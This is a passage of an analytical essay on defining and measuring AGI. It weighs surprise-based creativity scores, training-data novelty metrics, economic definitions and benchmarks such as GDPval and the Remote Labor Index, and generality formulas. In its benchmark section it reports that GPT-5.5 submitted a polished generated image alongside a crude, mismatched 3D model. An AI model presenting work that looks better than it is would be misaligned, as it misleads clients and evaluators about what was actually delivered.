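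The score therefore depends on the user as well as the system. Simonton illustrates this with two inventors who independently came up with the same improved water wheel in the California goldfields of the 1870s. Hesse saw it as a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device and didn't apply for a patent. Pelton started from a different place and got the idea after a chance event involving splashing water. The wheels were indistinguishable and equally useful, but Pelton's was more creative when judged by each inventor's own expectations, because the idea surprised Pelton more than it surprised Hesse.

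Disappointing answers can also score highly, because *l* is large whenever beliefs change a lot in either direction. If the expert expects 0.8 and the answer is worth only 0.1, *l* is 24.5 and the score is 2.45, more than five times what she gave the answer that worked. Tsao and his colleagues don't regard such an outcome as creative. They describe utility as relative to the state of the art, so an evaluator could reasonably assign zero utility to any answer that is no better than existing practice. Without some such rule, near-useless answers can outscore useful ones.

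### Learning what to expect

Users' expectations also change. After a few months the novice has seen the model solve many such problems, and he now expects a utility of 0.9 with a spread of 0.1. If the next answer is exactly that good, his beliefs don't change, so *l* is zero and so is the score, even though the model is no worse than before. The measure also rewards unreliability, because a model that was brilliant one time in ten and poor otherwise would still average at least 0.58 per answer with a user who went on expecting 0.2.

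This resembles the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it, which the historian Pamela McCorduck called an "odd paradox". It happened with chess and with reading printed text. Riedl's talking-cat story would have amazed almost anyone in 2014 and now surprises nobody. Under the usefulness-and-novelty criterion, a system that no longer surprises anybody really has become less intelligent, so the AI effect would not be a bias or a case of moving the goalposts, as people often describe it. That seems a good reason to doubt the criterion, at least in its simplest form.

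*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that as observations accumulate, each new one changes an observer's beliefs less, so long experience may also lead her to overlook a rare but meaningful anomaly. Someone who has read a thousand mediocre answers from a model will hardly revise her opinion of it after one superb answer, so she has to score each answer separately to notice the exception.

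### Scoring before the trial

All these calculations assume that the user has tried the answer, but often she has only read it. Suppose the novice reads a fluent explanation and his estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.9, with the same spreads as before. If he scores the answer before trying it, it gets 5.8. If he tries it first and finds that its utility is really 0.1, it gets about 0.04, so persuasion alone made the first score about 130 times as high.

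The risk is greatest for the outputs that score highest on the criterion. Simonton shows that when nobody knows an idea's utility in advance, good ideas and bad ones look the same until someone tests them. An answer whose merit is plain on reading has a high *v* and can't score well, so the high-scoring answers are ones that a reader can't easily judge. The remedy is to wait for the test, which may take until spring for a hydrologist, or much longer. Most geologists disbelieved continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912.

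### Fixing the reference group

An evaluator can stop the score from varying with the user by deciding in advance whose expectations count. Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creativity, for psychological) from ideas that are new in history (H-creativity, for historical). An evaluator using the historical standard would credit a model only for output that nobody had produced before.

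This removes the novice's ignorance from the calculation, but it has serious drawbacks. If a thousand hydrologists already know the fix, it scores zero, however much it helps the person who asked. The score is also provisional, because somebody may later find the same idea in an old journal. And a record of everything people have made can show that an idea is new, but not how likely people expected it to be to work.

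Patent law uses a more practical standard, which requires an invention to be non-obvious to a person with "ordinary skill in the art", meaning someone with the relevant expertise. The examiner doesn't simply accept the applicant's claim that it is. Under this standard, Hesse's wheel and Pelton's would have to get the same verdict. If someone like the hydrologist represents ordinary skill, the answer about flood forecasts scores 0.45 no matter who asked for it, and the expectations of overconfident beginners no longer affect the score.

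The evaluator must still choose the field. A fix that surprises every hydrologist may be routine to a programmer, and a language model answers questions from both. The evaluator must also choose a year for the person of ordinary skill. Professions learn, partly from the models themselves, so if the standard is updated, the AI effect returns as fast as the profession learns. A standard frozen at 2014 avoids this, but models would then always get credit for the talking-cat story.

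*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches for surprising scientific findings, using a language model's expectations as the reference. The system prompts the model several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the test results, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs. People rarely write down what they expect, but an evaluator can question a model as often as she likes. However, a scientist may not find the same results surprising.

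*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that when the model's starting beliefs are kept fixed, a hypothesis that follows from earlier discoveries can still register as surprising, because the observer hasn't taken those discoveries into account. Human experts revised their expectations in light of past findings in about half of cases. The score should therefore fall as the observer learns if it is meant to measure surprise, but not if it is meant to measure a system's intelligence.

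The expectations of a person with ordinary skill in a stated field and year are probably the best standard for comparing models, because each answer gets one score and readers can inspect the assumptions. This standard is less useful to a buyer. The hydrologist wants to learn things from a model that she doesn't already know, so her own expectations are the right ones for that purpose.

### Measuring novelty against training text

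The other remedy does without an observer's expectations and compares the output with the text the model learned from. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, built a metric of this kind from *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. They define originality, *o*, as the fraction of the *n*-grams in an output that never appear in the model's training data, using runs of four, five and six. Quality, *q*, is a rating from another language model, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

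novelty = 2*oq* / (*o* + *q*)

The harmonic mean, like multiplication in Simonton's formula, stops a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on the other. Gibberish with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

They applied the metric to story endings, lines of poetry and problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. The final version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, covers three families of models whose training data is public. Some base models, which have learned only to predict text, wrote less novel text than people did. Larger models and models further trained to follow instructions wrote more novel text, because their output was of higher quality. Prompting for novelty had a much smaller effect and often increased originality but lowered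 quality.

The poetry results in the first version show how the two parts combine. Measured in runs of five words, the human-written lines scored 0.36 for originality and 0.63 for quality. The small model OLMo-7B-Instruct had nearly the same quality, 0.62, but an originality of 0.71, so it beat the human lines on novelty, 0.59 to 0.36. The same model did clearly worse than the human solutions on the problems with everyday objects. When Padmakumar and colleagues made a base model choose less probable words, novelty rose at first, then fell as the text stopped making sense.

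The metric depends less on the observer, because neither a novice's ignorance nor a user's growing familiarity affects originality. But the evaluator needs the model's training data, which rules out the leading commercial models. She must also choose the text to compare against, and the choice can reverse a result. Padmakumar and colleagues found that further training raised originality relative to a model's own training data. In *AI as Humanity’s Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had found that such training lowered originality relative to a large collection of web text. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the different references explain the disagreement. If so, the measure still depends on the evaluator through her choice of reference text.

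New wording is also a poor measure of new ideas. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) treats verbatim novelty as an upper limit on novelty of meaning, because text that copies the wording almost certainly repeats the idea, and a paraphrase can repeat it too. The limit can be very loose. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, by Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), professional writers judged about 91% of the most *n*-gram-novel quarter of expressions not to be creative. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* instead searches the training text for passages with a similar meaning, and finds that models draw on that text over much longer stretches than earlier work had reported.

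Even a perfect comparison of meanings would measure novelty but not surprise. If the hydrologist's fix came from an old forum post in the training data, it would score close to zero, even though she had never heard of it and it corrected her forecasts. The quality score is also limited because the judging model only reads the output. That may be enough to judge a line of poetry, but not a flood forecast, which has to be tested.

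## Definitions by useful work alone

An evaluator who drops novelty and keeps usefulness avoids most of these difficulties. She only has to check whether the work was good, without finding out what anybody expected or searching the training data for earlier versions of an answer. The best-known definition of AGI takes this approach. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

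A pocket calculator fails this standard because it does only a small part of a few jobs and needs a person to operate it. A system with no original ideas might pass, since much paid work consists of doing familiar things well. The wording is ambiguous, because "most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and "outperform" could mean doing better work or doing equally good work for less money.

### The 100-billion-dollar threshold

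This vagueness became a practical problem in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. The software developer Simon Willison traces what happened next in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's definition, so the systems would have had to outperform people as well as be able to make that much money.

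Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it is an odd measure of what a system can do. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits would fall even though its own model was no worse. Profit also leaves out much of a system's usefulness because it excludes consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI's consumer surplus in the US is $172 billion a year.

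In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They revised the deal again six months later, and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. On 26 April OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), had restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI. By the time Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

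### A work trial for machines

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which is meant to keep the connection with work but make it testable. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

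Ng thinks the original Turing test rewarded the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, programs did better with the judges if they imitated human typing errors. He also distrusts fixed benchmarks, because developers tune their models to published questions, at least indirectly. Such tuning is much harder when a judge can invent any job. The training period is a good idea too, because new employees rarely know everything when they start.

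A single trial gives evidence about only one job. Ng's pass rule doesn't specify how many jobs a system must do, so a system could pass with a judge who chose bookkeeping and fail with one who chose the call centre. Judges would also set work of different difficulty, making it hard to compare models that faced different judges. Fixed benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

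### Two benchmarks of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. According to the research group Epoch AI, a specialist in the field compares two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional. The usual headline score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

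Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had already paid for. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, freelancers on the platform Upwork supplied the projects, and reviewers kept 240 of an initial 550. Three evaluators compare the model's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept them as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the model's work passes.

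| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 240 real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard | Wins or ties against a professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 6.3% (July 2026) |

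The last row shows why it is hard to settle the matter with a benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* shows the model matching or beating professionals on most GDPval tasks, while clients would reject nearly everything it produced for the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap probably arises because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index favours multimedia projects because evaluators must be able to judge the results by eye or ear. The index also excludes work that involves direct contact with clients, so it would not cover Ng's call centre.

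Neither benchmark contains a fair sample of the economy. Both also give the model complete instructions at the start and no further interaction, while most employees spend part of the day finding out what their boss wants. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, but not that whole jobs disappear.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase may come from a better harness. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Evaluators also have to look closely at the work. For one architecture project,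 GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. The Center also tried using a language model to rate the work, and this LLM judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure.

GDPval scores against professionals are harder to find for the newest models, and the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include one. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same dataset but compares models with each other, giving them Elo ratings. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, though Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro were within the margin of error. These ratings can't show whether any model outperforms people, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the scale by assigning 1600 to another model.

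These ratings can show whether a new model outperforms an old one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra, which Brockman said qualified as AGI, rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of this test, although it improved on several other tests of office work. On the usual Elo scale, that means losing about 56% of direct comparisons, on a benchmark built around economic value. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives an absolute score on 122 professional tasks with outcomes that can be checked. Astra passed 42.6% of them, and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%.

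Even with a perfect sample of work, evaluators would have to decide whether to count projects or their value. The projects in the Remote Labor Index cost their clients about $144,000 in total, but half of them cost $200 or less. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% while doing at most a sixth of the work by value. Scale AI also reports the dollar value of completed projects, which seems closer to the charter's wording.

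### What a forecast needs

The best argument for defining intelligence by work is that the definition tracks what most people will notice. Ng has met high-school students who avoid certain fields because they think AGI will soon make those fields pointless, and chief executives who choose projects on similar assumptions. They need to know whether a model can do the job, and it matters little to them whether it surprises its users or what happens inside it. Outsiders can also check whether it did the job by comparing its files with a professional's and judging whether a client would pay for them. Brockman called AGI a "spiritual concept", which nobody could test this way.

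The main objection is that economic value isn't a cognitive property. In a country where nearly everyone farms, a fleet of self-driving machines that ploughs, sows and harvests better than any person would meet the charter's definition, because it would be highly autonomous and would outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The same machines would not meet the definition in a country of accountants and nurses.

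Laws and prices can also affect whether a model meets such a definition. If a legislature required a human lawyer to draft every contract, a model that drafted excellent ones would immediately lose much of its economic value. The model itself may also lower prices. Once software can do a kind of work for pennies, that work makes up a smaller share of what people pay for. The remaining "economically valuable work" is increasingly work the software can't do, so a system could keep improving and still never qualify.

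A defender can rightly reply that a forecast of AI's effect on jobs has to account for prices, law and adoption. A government deciding which workers to retrain would learn more from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* than from a measure of pure cognitive ability. For that paper, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI performs on text-based job tasks. They found that AI is mostly improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This suggests preparing for broad change in many occupations instead of waiting for one profession to collapse.

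But the reply defends the definition as a forecasting tool, and the definition is incomplete even for that purpose. A model can outperform people at a task and still go unused because it isn't allowed to do the task or costs too much. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project in the Remote Labor Index and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged around $600 on average. The real figure would be lower, because many attempts cost less than the limit and a sensible client would choose projects the model is good at. Still, an employer can't decide whether to use the model from the automation rate alone. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, likewise finds that economic definitions can't settle claims about AGI without evidence that AI is replacing labour. It would be clearer to call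 these definitions measures of economic impact and reserve "intelligence" for something that doesn't depend on market prices.

### Speed without a creative spark

In a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked whether a future model that solved quantum gravity, and could explain how and why it had done so, would count as AGI. Deutsch agreed that it would, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Very few employers would pay for a theory of quantum gravity, so Altman's suggested test, unlike one based on ordinary work, would count a discovery with little market value. The article also points out that solving one problem, however hard, wouldn't show mastery of many subjects.

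Ben Goertzel described the reverse case in September 2026, when he complained that Astra only speeds up what he could do himself and has no creative spark. Musser notes that the extra speed does let him get more done. Under a definition based on useful work, Astra gets full credit for this, since an assistant who saves an expert's time is worth paying for. Under the usefulness-and-novelty criterion, it gets much less if its output was also roughly what Goertzel expected. His remark doesn't quite establish that, because he could be capable of producing an answer he didn't expect, like the shopkeeper with her multiplication.

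If Astra adds only speed, it's not obvious that it adds any intelligence. OpenAI sells a fast mode that runs Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price. Few customers would say they were buying a model twice as intelligent, because it is the same model and they just get its answers sooner. Similarly, an office that hires a second clerk gets through more paperwork without either clerk becoming cleverer.

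A definition of intelligence can't ignore time altogether. If time didn't matter, a program that tried every possible string of symbols in order would count as a superb mathematician, because it would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. The program is stupid because it needs so many wrong attempts, and a faster chip wouldn't change that. Needing fewer attempts seems to be a sign of intelligence, while the speed of each attempt depends mostly on hardware.

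However, taking fewer steps is only an advantage if the work remains good. Astra may have stopped too early on the GDPval tasks where it did worse than its predecessor. It took 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

Hardware speed can still determine which problems get solved. Turing's colleagues had a daily deadline for breaking Enigma, and a flood forecast has to arrive before the river rises. The meaning of "I could have done it myself" therefore depends on how long the job would have taken. Astra saves Goertzel an afternoon if the task would have taken him that long. But he would probably never have done a task that took forty years, so Astra's result is something he couldn't otherwise have had, even if he knew how to do every step.

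## Intelligence as generality

The pocket calculator, a difficult case for the usefulness-and-novelty criterion, is easy to classify if intelligence means generality, the range of different tasks a system can do well. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else, so it isn't intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, lists other specialists that outperform people, such as chess programs at chess and bats at interpreting sonar. Nobody calls these specialists more intelligent than humans, as we would have to if superhuman skill at one task were enough.

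People also cope better than these specialists when the task changes. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. The example comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which sets out their formula for generality.

### Universal intelligence

The formula scores an agent by adding up its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

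Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it wins money if it is right.
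- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total never exceeds 1, so no environment dominates by offering bigger prizes.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments that respect this limit.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

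Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

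Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess has a tiny weight and it gets little reward in any other environment. It ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, because that program can exploit some pattern in a vast number of environments.

Some papers dispute giving simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore fail in nearly every environment and still score well.

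Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding *K*(*μ*) requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations approach the true value without reaching it. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

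The choice of reference machine, the theoretical computer that runs the programs, is a more serious problem. It is like choosing a programming language, because an environment that is short to describe in one language may be long to describe in another. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters when the programs are long, but the formula puts those bits in the exponent, so a difference of 50 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

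Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can be large. They constructed an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one chosen rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable choice of machine gives this environment most of the weight, so an agent following any computable rule, even "always press the left button", can score almost the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score almost the minimum on another.

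Such languages are contrived, but Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of settling which machine is the natural one, and they concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". The formula still defines complete generality precisely, but it can't be used to determine which of two language models is more general.

### Separating breadth from performance

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, took a more practical approach and rated performance and generality separately. A system is "emerging" if it performs about as well as an unskilled person, "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. For example, the chess program Stockfish is a superhuman narrow system, and the ChatGPT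 of 2023 was an emerging general one.

This prevents excellent performance on one task from making up for a lack of breadth. However, the paper doesn't include a list of tasks, so evaluators must still decide what to test before calling a general system "competent". Wu (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese article on what would count as AGI, that DeepMind has also divided cognition into ten dimensions for evaluation.

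*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in the magazine Noema in October 2023, argued that the leading language models were already generally intelligent because of the breadth of their abilities. Earlier AI systems did the task their builders had trained them for. These models could discuss almost any topic in many languages, handle images as well as text, and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had specifically prepared them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models had many flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was primitive by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

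They were right that a mediocre generalist is still a generalist. But breadth only counts if the system does the tasks reasonably well, since a student who guesses every answer on every exam in the school also has a wide range, in a sense. People who agree on that can still disagree about how well the system must do them. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the essay appeared, was 27% of the way to AGI by the most detailed standard proposed since.

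### Ten domains of ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in them. They chose which abilities to include using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by using statistics to find which abilities tend to go together in more than a century of test results. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

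*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at their list. A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. They left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
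| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The points in each domain are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people think, and one each for planning and adaptation. Adaptation here means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and GPT-5 got no credit for it. Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Graders use the best tests available rather than a fixed question set, and they judge whether a model can do each kind of task, so two graders may arrive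 at different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones notes that the underlying theory doesn't specify the weights or how to combine the scores. These choices greatly affect the overall score because GPT-5's results varied so much between domains. It earned 29 of 30 points (97%) on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 8 of 30 (27%) on the three memory domains.

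The total can conceal serious gaps, such as the zeros for long-term memory storage. A well-educated adult remembers yesterday's conversation, but these models had to be given the context again each time. Developers work around this by feeding the model long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. They also say that a model with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. If an assistant keeps good notes, a customer may not care whether the memory is in the model or the harness until the notes get too long to use.

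*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average of the domain scores with a family of averages that penalise imbalance to varying degrees. For example, averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result lowers GPT-5 from 57% to 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores as Simonton's formula does, both models get zero overall because they score zero on memory.

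It is hard to say how the models of 2026 would score, because in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. That is clear progress, but no point on the index represents a well-educated adult, so nobody can convert the gain into a percentage of AGI.

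### Jagged profiles

These totals combine results from very different tasks. Combined scores are informative for people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this pattern the *g* factor, for general intelligence. An employer who learns that an applicant is good at algebra can safely assume that she can add.

The assumption is less safe for a language model. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. All the models did substantially worse on such problems than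 on the originals.

Mitchell argues that tests designed for people rely on assumptions that are false for language models, for instance that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. Legg and Hutter raised a similar worry in 2007. They wrote that a machine could get a respectable IQ score by combining special programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and other standard questions, yet be nearly useless at anything else.

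The kiwi problem is now dated evidence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November 2026, Mollick (2026) asked whether Anthropic's newest model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and decided that it was "almost" there. He found its weaknesses harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra's results are still uneven. According to Wu, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes. Some of that gap may only mean that AutomationBench is a harder test, because percentages from different benchmarks don't share a scale.

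An average score can be misleading when a model's performance varies across domains. Suppose one model succeeds at half the tasks in each of ten domains, and another succeeds at every task in five domains and none in the other five. Both average 50%, but the second model doesn't perform at that level in any domain.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence can't be reduced to a single scale, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to sort and weight them. Formulas that are about equally plausible will give the same system very different scores. They contrast the "familiar" intelligence typical of humans with the "strange intelligence" of AI, which comes from a different architecture and should therefore fail in different places. Image classifiers, for example, can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, a mistake no person would make.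 Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common criticism that such a mistake proves the system understands nothing. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, which would look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't. They also argue that enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from an AI system's high IQ score.

They seem right that one odd failure proves little, but a buyer has good reason to count failures that form a pattern. They may also overstate how arbitrary rankings are. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The choice of weights affects the order only when each model is better at something. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite some evidence that abilities rise together across models, from two studies in which various AI capabilities correlated strongly with the computing power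 used in training. An average can therefore help to compare models even if it can't predict how one will handle a particular job.

### Breadth without a single underlying ability

A defender of generality can also accept that no single ability lies behind the scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead, although other researchers think generality is itself the wrong goal. They define it as expected performance across tasks:

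*E*(*M*) = the average of *f*(*t*) when tasks *t* are drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*t*) is model *M*'s performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* describes how often each task comes up. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on letters, 0.5 on spreadsheets and 0.2 on scheduling. In an office where those tasks make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the work, its generality is 0.75. If letters and scheduling swap shares, its generality falls to 0.33. We can calculate both figures without assuming a hidden quantity called intelligence, and each is useful to an office with that mix of work. This definition makes the choice of *Q* explicit, but the evaluator still has to choose it, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weights remains unanswered.

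Dhar and colleagues agree that an average isn't enough, since one model may fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails on trivial ones. They borrow a second measure from the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and others. An evaluator arranges tasks by difficulty, plots the model's success rate at each level and calculates how far its successes spread along the scale. The measure is 1 divided by that spread, so it is high when a model succeeds reliably up to some level of difficulty and fails on harder tasks.

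For example, one model might solve every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond it, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 20. If tasks are spread evenly over the levels, both solve the same number, but the first gets twice the score for generality. The score captures much of what people mean by jaggedness, but it is only useful for comparing models with similar overall ability. A model that solved every task up to difficulty 20 would score lower than one that stopped at 10, because its successes cover more of the scale. The score also depends on how the evaluator defines difficulty. If difficulty means what people find hard, a model with unfamiliar strengths will look erratic even if its failures follow a consistent pattern of their own.

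Dhar and colleagues' evidence against intelligence-style benchmarks is suggestive but thin. They plotted models' scores on two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle tests, against their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better with users. The puzzle scores also did not track performance on question answering, extracting names and other items from text, or coding. The paper describes the correlation as "limited" but reports no coefficients, so it is hard to tell how weak it was. User votes are also an imperfect standard, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Still, the charts give buyers a reason to test a model on their own kind of work before trusting a puzzle score.

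### Generalists who never surprise an expert

None of these measures requires a system to tell anyone anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard covers what well-educated people commonly know and can do, and they deliberately left out the combined expertise of specialists. A model could score 100% and still produce nothing about flood forecasts that the hydrologist didn't learn as a student. The standard comes closest to testing originality with six points for fluency, which includes tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible. A long list can earn those points without including any idea that would surprise a designer.

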